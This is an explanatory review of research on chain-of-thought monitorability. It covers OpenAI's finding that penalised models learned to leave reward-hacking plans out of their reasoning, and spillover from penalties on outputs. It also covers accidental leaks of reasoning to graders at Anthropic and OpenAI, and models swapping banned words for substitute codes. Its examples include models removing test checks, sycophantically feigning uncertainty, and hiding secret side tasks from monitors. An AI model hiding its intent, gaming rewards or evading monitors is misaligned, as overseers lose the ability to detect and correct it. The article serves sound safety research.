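OpenAI writes that the penalised model "learned to hide its intent", which could mean that it left its plan out of the chain of thought or that it wrote the plan in an encoded form. A better reader can help only if the plan was encoded.

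According to thezvi, the paper similarly distinguishes unfaithful reasoning, which lacks information needed to predict the behaviour, from reasoning that isn't legible to the monitor.

The evidence in OpenAI's experiment suggests that the model left its plans to hack out of its reasoning rather than encoding them. The researchers describe hacks that the model "did not explicitly reason about", and they don't report finding encoded reasoning. Removing the checks from a test also takes very little planning, so the model didn't need to write the plan down. The last line of reasoning in the printed transcript is incomplete but in English. In it, the model proposes to fix the function "or test adapted to behavior", which a suspicious reader might take as a hint that the test is about to change.

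The same transcript contains the instruction "Depurate differently". This is probably language mixing of the kind seen in QwQ rather than a code, because *depurar* is the ordinary Spanish verb for debugging, which fits the sentence.

One transcript can't settle what happened across a whole training run, and researchers could test the question directly. Anwar and colleagues give a bound that helps to show how:

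δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

Here X is the task, Z is the chain of thought and Y is whether the model cheats. The mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the reasoning reveals about the cheating beyond what the task already reveals. The bound applies to δ, the accuracy that a perfect monitor gains by reading the reasoning. If the mutual information is 0.02 (in natural units), the gain can't exceed √0.04, or 20 percentage points. If the model leaves everything relevant out of its reasoning, the mutual information is zero and no monitor can gain accuracy by reading it.

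If the penalised model reasoned in a code, its chain of thought could contain a lot of information that an outside monitor couldn't use but the model itself might still be able to read. Anwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained to write steganographic reasoning was its own best monitor. One test would therefore be to have the penalised model judge its own chains of thought. Predicting cheating much better than other monitors of similar ability would suggest a code. A second test would be to reword the reasoning and see whether the model could still use it. OpenAI reports neither test in its summary.

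In the smaller replication, another model graded the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. After training against the monitor on the programming problems, the reasoning scored 4.0 for legibility and only 1.7 for coverage. These scores are what we would expect if the model omitted some of its reasoning, although a grader could also give a well-disguised hidden message full marks for legibility.

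The coverage score was even lower, at 0.8, in the run without a monitor penalty, which is odd because the penalty made the monitor less accurate. This may be partly because the penalised model hacked less. A grader may also see detailed but irrelevant working as more complete than short working.

In two further tasks in the replication, the model's reasoning became misleading even though it was not penalised. In one, a faulty checker accepted any negative number as the answer to a maths problem. The model learned to write correct intermediate steps and then give a negative number as its answer to exploit the fault.

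In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) found the same thing with larger models. They trained three open models on rewards that contradicted the instructions. On one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward went only to answers that exceeded it. In their reasoning, the models wrote mainly about staying within the limit, then produced answers up to three times too long. Across three such tasks, a monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. In some runs, the reasoning shrank to almost nothing.

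These results show that reasoning can omit what a model is doing even without a penalty, so removing the penalty does not guarantee openness. Training can also put pressure on the reasoning by accident. But the comparison between OpenAI's two runs is still good evidence that the penalty caused the omission in that case, because the baseline model had the same kind of tasks and no penalty, and its reasoning stayed open.

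A model can hide a cheat by omission only if the cheat needs little written planning, but the range of such cheats may be growing. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that models which predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, and that some changes of architecture improve this ability too. A model that can work out more without writing it down can carry out more elaborate cheats without mentioning them.

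### OpenAI's advice and the monitorability tax

Baker and his colleagues recommend that developers avoid putting strong optimisation pressure directly on the chains of thought of frontier models. The reasoning may then contain things a company wouldn't want to publish, so they suggest using a separate model to summarise or clean up the text for users and keeping the original for the monitor.

A developer who follows this advice gives up the early gain in honest solutions. OpenAI judges that a small improvement in ability may not be worth the loss of an effective monitor.

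Such a trade-off is usually called a monitorability tax. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) applies the term to a choice between models. A small model that reasons at length can roughly match a large one that reasons briefly, and a monitor can learn more from its chain of thought. However, the small model needs more computation and may give slightly worse results. OpenAI compared models whose initial training used amounts of computing power that differed by a factor of about 100. It trained each size only once, and one middle size was well off the trend, so it is uncertain how large the tax is.

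thezvi thinks a large tax would be worth paying out of self-interest. For most important work, he argues, a customer would gladly pay several times the price for a system that was 10% more reliable. He also concedes that a developer bears all of the cost and gets only part of the benefit, since some of the benefit goes to everyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom he quotes, doubts that companies will hold to the recommendation if less readable reasoning turns out to perform better.

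Evan Hubinger of Anthropic supports the advice but warns that it isn't a complete solution, because a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of its reasoning even if the developer had never penalised that reasoning.

OpenAI's results give some reason to apply pressure anyway, because they show that a light penalty can produce a model that is both more capable and better behaved. But it is hard to know when to stop. Flagged cheating falls in the early phase because the model cheats less, and it stays low in the later phase because the monitor misses the cheats. A developer who has only the monitor's reports would see little difference between the two phases. OpenAI therefore advises "extreme caution" even with light supervision.

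A penalty on incriminating text is also only one kind of pressure. Anwar and colleagues rewarded reasoning for being informative about the output that followed it. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt earned a bonus based on this score:

score = ln(probability of the output after its own reasoning) − ln(average probability of that output after each of the 16 chains)

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its actual reasoning and 0.05 after each of the other 15 chains. The average over all 16 chains is about 0.097, and the score is about 2.1. If the output is equally likely whatever reasoning comes before it, the score is zero. Harmless reasoning followed by an unrelated cheat therefore gets a low score, and nobody has to specify the cheat in advance.

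The team combined this bonus with the monitor penalty that had previously led to hidden cheating. The model unlearned the hack on the programming problems and never learned it on the maths problems. On a third task, translating theorems into a formal language, hacking fell but didn't stop. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) propose a separate training stage with a related objective in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. It restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three models whose reasoning had been deliberately degraded. They present it as an addition to shielding reasoning from direct pressure, not a replacement.

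Yan and Hewitt found a remedy that does not reward the reasoning. They had a language model guess from scored attempts what the reward favoured, then added the guess to the prompt during training. The model being trained began to write about the real reward. On a coding task, for example, it wrote "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

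This evidence is much weaker than a frontier training run would provide. The informativeness bonus is also calculated from the model's own probabilities, so a private code that the model can read would score as well as plain English. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen in theory but report that it generally didn't. When they told a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, that the grader favoured reasoning from which the answer was predictable, the share of its chains of thought that contained the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. A second model classified fewer than 1% as explicit attempts to game the score.

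## Training pressure that reaches the reasoning by accident

OpenAI's experiment suggested that developers can let graders score a model's answers and actions but should not show them its chain of thought. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since shown graders the chain of thought by mistake. There is also evidence that a model's reasoning can change even when developers follow this precaution.

### Pressure that nobody applies on purpose

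In July 2025, four months after OpenAI's experiment, Korbak and co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations published a position paper. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and take them into account when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint. They didn't call for a ban on supervising the reasoning, and thought a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

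The paper also describes how training can affect the reasoning even when no reward depends on it directly. A model usually produces its reasoning and its answer with the same parameters, so training the answers to score well with a preference model may also change the reasoning. People who rate answers may also see the reasoning and let it influence their ratings.

Bug fixing can have a similar effect. If developers find flawed tasks by reading the chain of thought, they fix the reward hacks that models write about, while unmentioned ones keep earning reward in later training runs. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a precaution against this. When a monitor reveals a subtle problem, staff build a separate evaluation that recreates it, test possible fixes on that evaluation, and take the training data from a third source. This weakens the pressure but can't remove it, because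 staff still act on what the monitors report.

### How a penalty on the answer changes the reasoning

Drori and colleagues (2026), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, tested the precaution by training models with a penalty that depended only on the final output and checking whether the reasoning changed anyway. They call such a change feedback spillover and derive two causes of it from the policy gradient.

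Suppose an attempt earns T for completing the task and P for how the answer looks, where P is zero or negative. Leaving out the baseline, the update is:

change in parameters ∝ (T + P) × ∇ log π(reasoning) + (T + P) × ∇ log π(answer | reasoning)

The grader never reads the reasoning, but P appears in both the reasoning and the answer because the update reinforces everything the model wrote in a response that scored well.

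**Conditional spillover** happens because a model writes its answer after its reasoning, so the answer is more likely to mention something that the reasoning has already mentioned. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a model always completes the task by reading the solution from a file, and earns one point unless its answer mentions the file. The answer mentions the file 60% of the time when the reasoning does, and 10% of the time when the reasoning doesn't. The average rewards are 0.4 and 0.9, so training favours reasoning that leaves the file out.

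**Parametric spillover** occurs because the update that makes a clean answer more likely changes parameters that also produce the reasoning. A model that learns not to mention a file in its answers may also become less likely to mention it in its reasoning.

Each cause has its own remedy. "Mind & face" uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer, so training the answer model can't change the reasoning model. "Reward targeting" removes P from the left half, so the reasoning earns credit only for completing the task. In the example, both kinds of reasoning would then earn a reward of 1.

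Each remedy addresses only one of the two causes. In a comment on an earlier research note about the same work, the team reported that using separate models hadn't fully prevented spillover, which they took as some evidence for the conditional kind.

### Three tests of the remedies

The team's own summary, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, describes three experiments with Qwen models and reports averages over ten runs.

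In the first, an 8-billion-parameter model had to solve a puzzle and submit its answer to a Python script. The researchers randomised the answer, so the model could only succeed reliably by reading the script. They penalised outputs that contained "verifier", the prompt's name for the script. In another version, they penalised outputs that a language model judged to be talking about reading the script. With either penalty, the model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning mentioned reading the script less often. Using both remedies removed the spillover entirely and kept the reward high.

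In another experiment, researchers gave a 4-billion-parameter model questions with randomised answers, along with hints such as a professor's opinion of which answer was correct. When they penalised answers that mentioned the hint, the model kept using it but wrote about it much less in its reasoning. Each remedy kept the reasoning open about the hint but lowered the training reward, and using both together brought the reward close to zero. Because the reward combines success on the task with the penalty, a low reward could result from wrong answers, answers that mentioned the hint, or some of each.

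In the remaining experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and was penalized for writing out the expanded derivative in its answer. The model stopped writing the expanded derivative in its reasoning too, and using both remedies together brought most of it back at the same reward. A reader objected that this wasn't obfuscation, because a model that no longer writes the expanded derivative has stopped doing what the penalty was meant to discourage. The team agreed and now treats the result as a case where a penalty on outputs greatly changed how a model reasons.

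According to the paper's abstract, the remedies improve the combination of monitorability and task performance, but the team's summary limits this claim to two of the three experiments. One of those two is the polynomial task, which did not involve hiding, so the remedies have one clear success against hiding and one failure with serious drawbacks.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had cautioned that the earlier note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025), used a single task and that its reward hack needed little or no reasoning. The later paper addresses the first point but not really the second, since copying an answer from a hint or a file is also easy. The team says its results are compatible with earlier findings that obfuscation doesn't seem to occur when a model needs its chain of thought to do the task. Their models left out steps they didn't need to write, or claimed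 to have used one method when they had clearly used another.

### Silence on tasks the model never trained on

A follow-up project, *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises to unseen tasks*, tested whether a model that learns not to mention reward hacks on some tasks also fails to mention them on others. The researchers trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models on multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information, such as a grader's scores or the user's own opinion. The prompt told the model to ignore the leak, but the reward went to answers that followed it. In some runs they penalised the model for revealing this hack in its reasoning, and in others only for revealing it in the summary written afterwards.

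Both penalties led to hidden hacking on tasks outside the training set. In one run that penalised only summaries, a user believed that essential oils were the right treatment for a burn. The model pretended to be unsure about basic first aid, then chose the user's answer. It had never trained on medical questions or on questions that rewarded agreeing with the user. In other chains of thought, the model discussed the grammar of the question, or worked through the question normally and still gave the rewarded answer.

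This is evidence that such transfer can happen, but not of how often it does. The published graphs for the 4-billion-parameter model show the clearest cases from four runs, and the tasks again needed no written reasoning. When the researchers removed the tags around the leaked information, models trained with a penalty on their reasoning still hid their hacking on some tasks but not others.

### Anthropic's leaks

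Anthropic's first public admission of such accidental pressure concerned Claude Opus 4. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report* quotes the company as saying that its training had probably discouraged models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. Staff had misunderstood one another, and the confusion emerged only when METR asked questions. Anthropic said the review had supported changes to its training meant to make its models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

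In April 2026, Anthropic reported a technical error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected customers. The code that calculated the reward had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases, preference models also received the reasoning. The affected tasks were computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In its description of the error, Anthropic doesn't explain how staff found it.

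More leaks came to light later. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes revised estimates from a report that Anthropic published in August:

| Model | April 2026 disclosure | August 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | affected, share not given | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | affected, share not given | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 1.4% |
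| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.7% |

The figure for Mythos Preview fell, perhaps because the August estimate counts only leaked episodes that Anthropic went on to train on. Even so, thezvi describes the estimates as lower bounds. He quotes Anthropic as saying it had believed it had removed almost all the sources of leakage, but then found more. According to Webull, an investment platform, new controls aim to bring the share below 0.1%.

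### Did the leaks change Mythos Preview?

Leaking the chain of thought to a grader doesn't necessarily penalize incriminating reasoning. Reward code that checks a spreadsheet, for example, might receive the chain of thought and never use it. A preference model is more worrying because it may well give a lower score to a response whose reasoning looks bad.

In April, Anthropic didn't know how much the error had affected the model's reasoning. It reported that Mythos Preview solved maths problems just as well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, which is good evidence that the model wasn't using a code on those problems. But the main effect in the OpenAI experiment was that the model left things out of its reasoning, and a model that does this would easily pass a paraphrase test.

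SHADE-Arena, a more relevant evaluation, requires a model to carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic called this a modest but notable improvement in the model's control over what it writes. According to thezvi, the August report concludes that the leaks substantially damaged monitorability in Mythos Preview, although Anthropic saw no sign that its reasoning had become less faithful.

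That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, which alone could explain its better secret-keeping. A stronger test would compare Mythos Preview with a copy trained without the error.

A commenter on one of Redwood Research's posts suggested an easier test. The April error affected only certain kinds of task, so researchers could compare how Mythos Preview controls its reasoning on those tasks and on others, such as programming. A difference would suggest that the leak had an effect. Finding no difference wouldn't rule that out, because the smaller Qwen models also stayed silent on tasks they hadn't trained on.

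### How easy the error was to catch

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* treats the leaks mainly as an organisational failure. Besides the 8% error and the confusion over Opus 4, it lists an earlier fault that exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after finding that fault. Such errors do limited harm in current models, but similar carelessness with a much more dangerous model could lead a developer to trust a misleading safety test.

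Redwood admits it is speculating about what happened inside the company. It suspects that many teams built training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken one person a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of weeks. One suggestion is to read exactly what the reward code received in 100 random samples.

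The arithmetic supports this for Mythos Preview. If 8% of episodes leak, the chance that 100 random samples include none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. But if the August figure of 0.2% for Opus 4.6 is right, the same audit would have had only an 18% chance of finding a leak, and a 95% chance would have required about 1,500 samples. So Redwood's estimate of a few hours looks too optimistic for Opus 4.6, though the post predates the August figures.

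Redwood's other proposal is better at catching rare leaks. A program could change only the chain of thought in a finished attempt and recalculate the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reasoning is affecting it. Because no person has to read the samples, a developer could run this check on every training task.

Redwood also credits Anthropic with disclosing the errors voluntarily and with a risk assessment that didn't depend much on being able to monitor the chain of thought. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood doubts that the leaks are the main problem. He guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, largely because of pressure from ordinary training. Anthropic's models don't distinguish sharply between the space for thinking and the answer, and sometimes think in the answer, so training on the answer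 affects how they think. This is close to the spillover that Drori and colleagues found, although Greenblatt offers it as an opinion rather than a measurement.

He expects such pressure to reduce a model's propensity to think out loud more than its need to. Anthropic makes a similar distinction. It doesn't trust any model to give a complete account of its reasoning, but it argues that if Mythos Preview leaves a topic out of its chain of thought, the model probably isn't doing long, step-by-step reasoning about that topic. If both are right, the leaks matter more for simple misbehaviour than for elaborate plans.

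### OpenAI's 1.5%

The same post congratulated OpenAI on seemingly keeping such pressure off its models' reasoning, but OpenAI later disclosed a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that language models used as graders could read the chain of thought during the training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI found the problem after it built an automated system to detect such exposure and ran it on past training.

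OpenAI concluded that substantial damage was unlikely. Graders gave much the same rewards whether or not they could see the reasoning, and the models' scores on OpenAI's monitorability tests stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found the score unaffected. This comparison is missing for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking either.

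Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, saying the evidence removed about 80% of the concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the models. His remaining concern was effects too small for these tests to detect. OpenAI had checked that a grader that could see the reasoning and one that couldn't agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see it and had slightly different prompts. If the two graders that couldn't see the reasoning disagree on 3% of attempts, the comparison could easily miss disagreement on an extra 1% caused by the reasoning.

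A small effect could still matter in a very large training run. The reviewer imagined a run of ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of them went through the affected grader, and the reasoning changed the verdict 1% of the time, those cases would involve 1.5 billion tokens.

He also described damage that the monitorability score might not detect. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in one in every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marks down only those. They would make up 15 in every million attempts across the whole run. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the desire while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. A monitor would probably still catch it planning something harmful, but the developers would have lost an early sign that something was wrong. He estimated a roughly 3% chance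 that the training had suppressed anything of this kind.

OpenAI's own experiments are somewhat reassuring. In all but one, training put pressure on the reasoning in more samples than it had for any released model, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured didn't change substantially. The reviewer found this convincing for those properties, but thought that rare admissions of bad motives might respond to the pressure at a different rate.

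### What a later model inherits

Both companies sometimes train new models to imitate text from older ones, so an error in one model's training can affect its successors. Imitation makes every token in an example more likely, including the reasoning tokens. Suppose an older model edits a test so that it passes and doesn't mention this in its chain of thought. A new model that imitates the transcript learns both to edit the test and to leave the edit out of its reasoning, even if no grader sees the new model's reasoning.

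Anthropic says that early in training, Mythos Preview imitated transcripts from earlier models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. OpenAI may have passed on o3's odd vocabulary in the same way.

Filtering the transcripts can add to the problem. Anthropic says it screened some of the transcripts it used with filters that had access to the chain of thought. Suppose that 30 of 100 transcripts contain cheating, and the model admits it in 20 of them. A filter that discards every transcript with an admission leaves 80, of which 10 contain cheating. The share with cheating falls from 30% to 12.5%, but the model admits none of the cheating that remains. Anthropic doesn't say what its filters looked for, so the example shows only what such a filter could do.

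Even transcripts from an undamaged model might have some effect. A commenter on Redwood Research's review suggested that imitating reasoning could teach a model that its chain of thought ought to look presentable. The commenter guessed that this wouldn't matter much if the imitation came before reinforcement learning.

thezvi thinks the leaks permanently reduce how far anyone can rely on the chain of thought, in future Anthropic models as well as the affected ones. "Permanently" may be too strong, since a developer could stop using the affected transcripts, and later training could make a model's reasoning more open again. But replacing them is difficult when the older models have the same kind of history. To measure the inheritance, researchers could take two copies of one base model, have one imitate transcripts from a model whose reasoning had leaked to its graders and the other imitate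 transcripts from a copy trained without the leak, and then give both the same reinforcement learning. If the first copy used hints just as often but mentioned them less, it would have inherited the silence.

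## Substitute words after a ban on particular words

A model that doesn't need to write a plan down can omit the plan from its reasoning and still carry it out. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for using words that it did need in its reasoning. The model replaced those words with other strings and kept solving the task in the same way.

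The researchers tried this because customers or regulators may object to harmful-looking language in a chain of thought, and a developer might respond by training it away. The crudest way to do that is to penalise a list of words.

### Coins, multiplication and tumpuses

The clearest results come from a task about a coin. The prompt describes a series of turns, each of which either flips the coin or leaves it alone, and the model has to say which side is up at the end. *Can LLMs learn steganographic reasoning via RL*, a forum post whose results went into the paper, describes how the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on this task with the reward:

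reward = task reward − monitor penalty

The task reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The monitor, a simple program, searched the chain of thought for "Heads", "Tails", "H" and "T", and the penalty was proportional to the number of matches. The prompt contained no instruction to use a code.

The post also covers a multiplication task, in which the model has to break a large product into smaller ones, and a logic puzzle that chains facts about invented creatures called tumpuses and rompuses.

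| Task | Banned from the reasoning | What the model wrote instead |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | "Heads", "Tails", "H", "T" | S and D in several runs; P and D, R and L, or look-alike characters for H and T in one run each |
| Multiplication | About 70 ways of writing "*" or "multiply" | ∗, a different character that looks like an asterisk |
| Logic puzzle | "tumpus", "tumpuses" | "tumpsus" |

The researchers had asked ChatGPT for a list of synonyms of "multiply", but the trained model still found a symbol that wasn't on it. A person would hardly notice the different asterisk, and would take "Polly is a tumpsus" for a typo. These substitutes got past the program without making the reasoning harder for a person to follow. The letters in the coin task do make it harder, because a reader has to work out what S or R stands for.

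The coin model that the researchers examined most closely got 98% of its answers right, so the ban can have lowered its accuracy by at most two percentage points.

### Why most runs didn't find a code

Suppose, for illustration, that a problem has six turns, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and each banned word reduces the reward by 0.1. Ordinary working names the side after each turn, using six banned words, so a correct answer earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Guessing without any working is right half the time, for an average reward of 0.5. Working in substitute letters earns close to 1, but until the model finds them, it gets more reward by guessing.

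Something like this happened when the penalty started too early. The model shortened its reasoning to almost nothing, and its performance collapsed. The researchers therefore began by penalising only "Heads" and "Tails", which taught the model to be concise, and then added a smaller penalty for the single letters.

Even with the final settings, only one of three runs learned to answer correctly and avoid the penalty. The others could get stuck on reasoning such as "Flip 1: H, Flip 2: T", even though changing a single H to any other letter would have raised the reward. This surprised the researchers, but training can reinforce only what the model tries. If the model writes a different letter once in every 100,000 opportunities, it will do so in about one of every 17,000 attempts at a six-turn problem.

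Several results support this explanation. When the researchers prompted the model to say "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, it learned quickly every time. Adding ready-made coded answers to the training batches also sped up learning, and adding more sped it up further. Without such help, successful runs often made no progress for a while and then improved sharply.

The researchers raised the training bonus for varied output to 20 times its default size to encourage the model to experiment. They didn't test which of their adjustments mattered. A few quick runs with a 7-billion-parameter model gave similar results. The researchers caution that a large developer would sample far more attempts during training, which would make a rare discovery more likely.

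### Testing whether the letters did any work

The model with the 98% score wrote S, L, R, L, S and R for six turns and then answered "Heads". The researchers read R as heads, L as tails and S as "same side as before". On that reading, the coin starts on heads and stays there, goes to tails, then heads, then tails, stays on tails, and ends on heads, which matches the answer.

To test whether the model used these letters, the researchers wrote the start of its reasoning and let it continue. They took 320 samples and measured accuracy for each opening.

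| Opening supplied to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| "Flip 1:" | 98% |
| "Flip 1: R" | 56% |
| "Flip 1: L" | 55% |
| "Flip 1: S" | 50% |

Supplying an opening did not lower accuracy until the opening contained a letter. The scores of about 50% in the last three rows are better explained by the model trusting the letter than by confusion, although guessing would also score 50%. If the first turn flips the coin in half the problems, a letter chosen in advance will be wrong about half the time. A model that trusted the letter and did everything else correctly would then get about half its answers right, while one that ignored it would still score 98%. After reading some of the transcripts, the researchers thought the model did continue as though the letter were correct.

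The slightly higher scores for R and L could mean that the model occasionally corrected a wrong letter. With 320 samples the margin of error is about 5.5 points, so the difference could also be mostly chance.

Schulz and colleagues identify a weakness in this kind of test, which they also used. A planted error puts a model in an unfamiliar situation, so the test shows only whether the model follows the written step or its internal working when the two disagree. They also note that a transformer can, in principle, solve this kind of problem without writing down each step. The final side depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, and the network can compute this across many tokens in parallel.

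In the failed runs, when the 3-billion-parameter model stopped writing its reasoning, it could no longer do the task. Together with the planted letters, this is good evidence that the model relied on its written reasoning. The evidence is more direct than any available for o3's "overshadow" or "marinade".

But the test covered only the model that wrote R, L and S. The more common code used S and D, which the post treats as substitutes for heads and tails. A commenter suggested that the letters might stand for "same" and "different". In that case they would repeat the instructions, and the model would still have to work out the final side, perhaps by counting the Ds. Two flips in a row would distinguish these readings. Starting from heads, a model that records the coin's side would write D, S, and one that records changes would write D, D.

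### Names the model hadn't seen in training

A model that replaces "Heads" with R may have learned only that one substitution. Skaf and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn a rule. They banned names that belonged to a single class and kept some of them out of training. According to the abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings, which list the paper under McCarthy, Skaf and colleagues (2025), the model developed an encoding for the whole class and could apply it to the names it hadn't seen.

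Suppose that training penalises "Anna", "Boris" and "Clara". A model could learn to write 17, 42 and 63 for them, but it would then have no code for "David". If it instead wrote the alphabet position of each name's first letter, giving 1, 2 and 3, it could write 4 for "David" without further training. Kottur and colleagues' agents similarly lacked codes for new objects when they gave each object its own symbols.

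The paper shows its success rates for the unseen names in charts without stating the percentages, so it is hard to say how reliable the rule was. Still, the result suggests that adding a forgotten name to a list of banned words may achieve little if the model already has a way to write it. But a general rule is usually easier to work out than a set of unrelated substitutions, because each name a reader decodes gives a clue to the others.

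### The dispute over "steganographic"

The paper calls this steganographic because the model keeps the same method and encodes it in different strings. Schulz and colleagues use "steganographic" only when the text also appears to be about something else. They class this result as encoded reasoning because "Flip 1: S, Flip 2: L" is clearly a record of coin flips, and any reader can see that the letters must stand for something.

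Their description is somewhat inconsistent, because they define encoded reasoning as illegible but say elsewhere that the reasoning in Skaf's experiments stayed legible. Both descriptions have some basis, since a reader has to decode S, L and R but not "tumpsus". A reader who also has the list of flips could probably work out the letters after a few examples, so the letters are a very weak code. "Encoded reasoning" describes them better than "steganographic reasoning" does, but neither term fits a misspelling.

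The forum post reports that models can learn "encoded" reasoning, then lists the letters under "steganographic" strategies. The reader who proposed "same" and "different" also objected to the label, arguing that the code has no private key. He thought an untrained copy of the same model, used as the monitor, might well understand the letters.

Later papers haven't settled on a term either. Liu and colleagues, who include four of Skaf's co-authors, cite the experiment as an example of how pressure on a chain of thought may lead to encoded reasoning, but also say it shows models embedding information "steganographically" in natural-seeming text. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) lists the experiment among early signs of steganographic capabilities.

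That paper also proposes a measure, the steganographic gap, which compares how useful a text is to someone who can decode it and to someone who can't. For the coin letters, the gap would be large for a program that only searches for "Heads" and small for a person who has worked out what R means.

The ordinary penalty did not teach the model to reason inside an innocent-looking text, though the choice of word in the title could lead someone who read only the title to think it had. In September 2026, Schulz and colleagues reported that models learn encoded reasoning far more readily than steganographic reasoning, although they learned an easy version of steganographic reasoning when the cover text was convenient for hiding information. Those models were instructed to encode their reasoning, whereas the coin model had only a penalty, so the comparison measures how hard each skill is to learn,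 not how often it would arise by itself.

### Matching words and reading for meaning

A program that matches strings penalises only particular spellings, so the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to keep the thought and change how it is written. The researchers noticed that their models tended to find synonyms and misspellings before anything like a real code. Those changes would not avoid a penalty from a monitor that understands the text, because "each tumpsus is a rompus" means the same as the original sentence.

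To get past a monitor that reads for meaning, a model would have to omit the incriminating part (as in OpenAI's 2025 experiment), find a code the monitor can't follow, or mislead it in some other way. In the coin task, changing a single letter earned some extra reward. But with this kind of monitor, a half-finished code might earn nothing, which would make a complete one harder to reach through small improvements.

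This is an inference from how the rewards work, since the researchers trained only against word-matching programs. They list a language-model monitor as an obvious next step, but warn that it would have its own weaknesses, which a model could exploit.

Word filters can also mislead developers who use them. A developer who only counted banned words in the coin transcripts would think the ban had worked, even though they would notice the odd letters at once if they read a few transcripts.

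A more realistic version of the experiment would need a cheat that the model can't carry out without written reasoning. According to the forum post, the hacks in OpenAI's experiment don't seem to meet that condition. One commenter asked whether anyone knew of a realistic training environment with such a cheat.

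## GPT-6 Astra's shorter and less monitorable reasoning

The coin-flip model changed how it wrote its reasoning only after training under a penalty. A model that could do this on request would be more worrying, because it could hide its reasoning without such training. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models were very bad at changing how they write their reasoning on request. By September, OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was much better at this and also wrote less reasoning.

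### Instructions about the reasoning itself

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain words, or adding a given word to every sentence. The controllability score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

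The study covered 13 reasoning models. Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, lists five that OpenAI runs itself, three Claude models and five open ones. OpenAI reports scores from 0.1% to 15.4%, but The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a top score of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ranges may differ because OpenAI's covers "any current frontier model", and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about a year old by then.

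The models scored far higher, between 37.8% and 69.3%, when the instructions concerned their final answers, so they could generally understand the instructions. Told to avoid the word "XOR" in its reasoning, GPT-5.2 noted that it had already used the word, then used it four more times. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most four percentage points.

Controllability was somewhat higher in larger models, and it fell with longer reasoning and during reinforcement learning. In one run that OpenAI followed, the controllability score of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, fell by more than a factor of ten as the model trained on maths problems with checkable answers.

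Longer reasoning can by itself lower the score a great deal. A model with a 95% chance of following the instruction in each sentence will follow it in all of 10 sentences 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), but in all of 50 sentences only 8% of the time. Outcome-based training often lengthens reasoning, as it did for R1-Zero, so some of OLMo's drop may reflect longer chains rather than a loss of skill.

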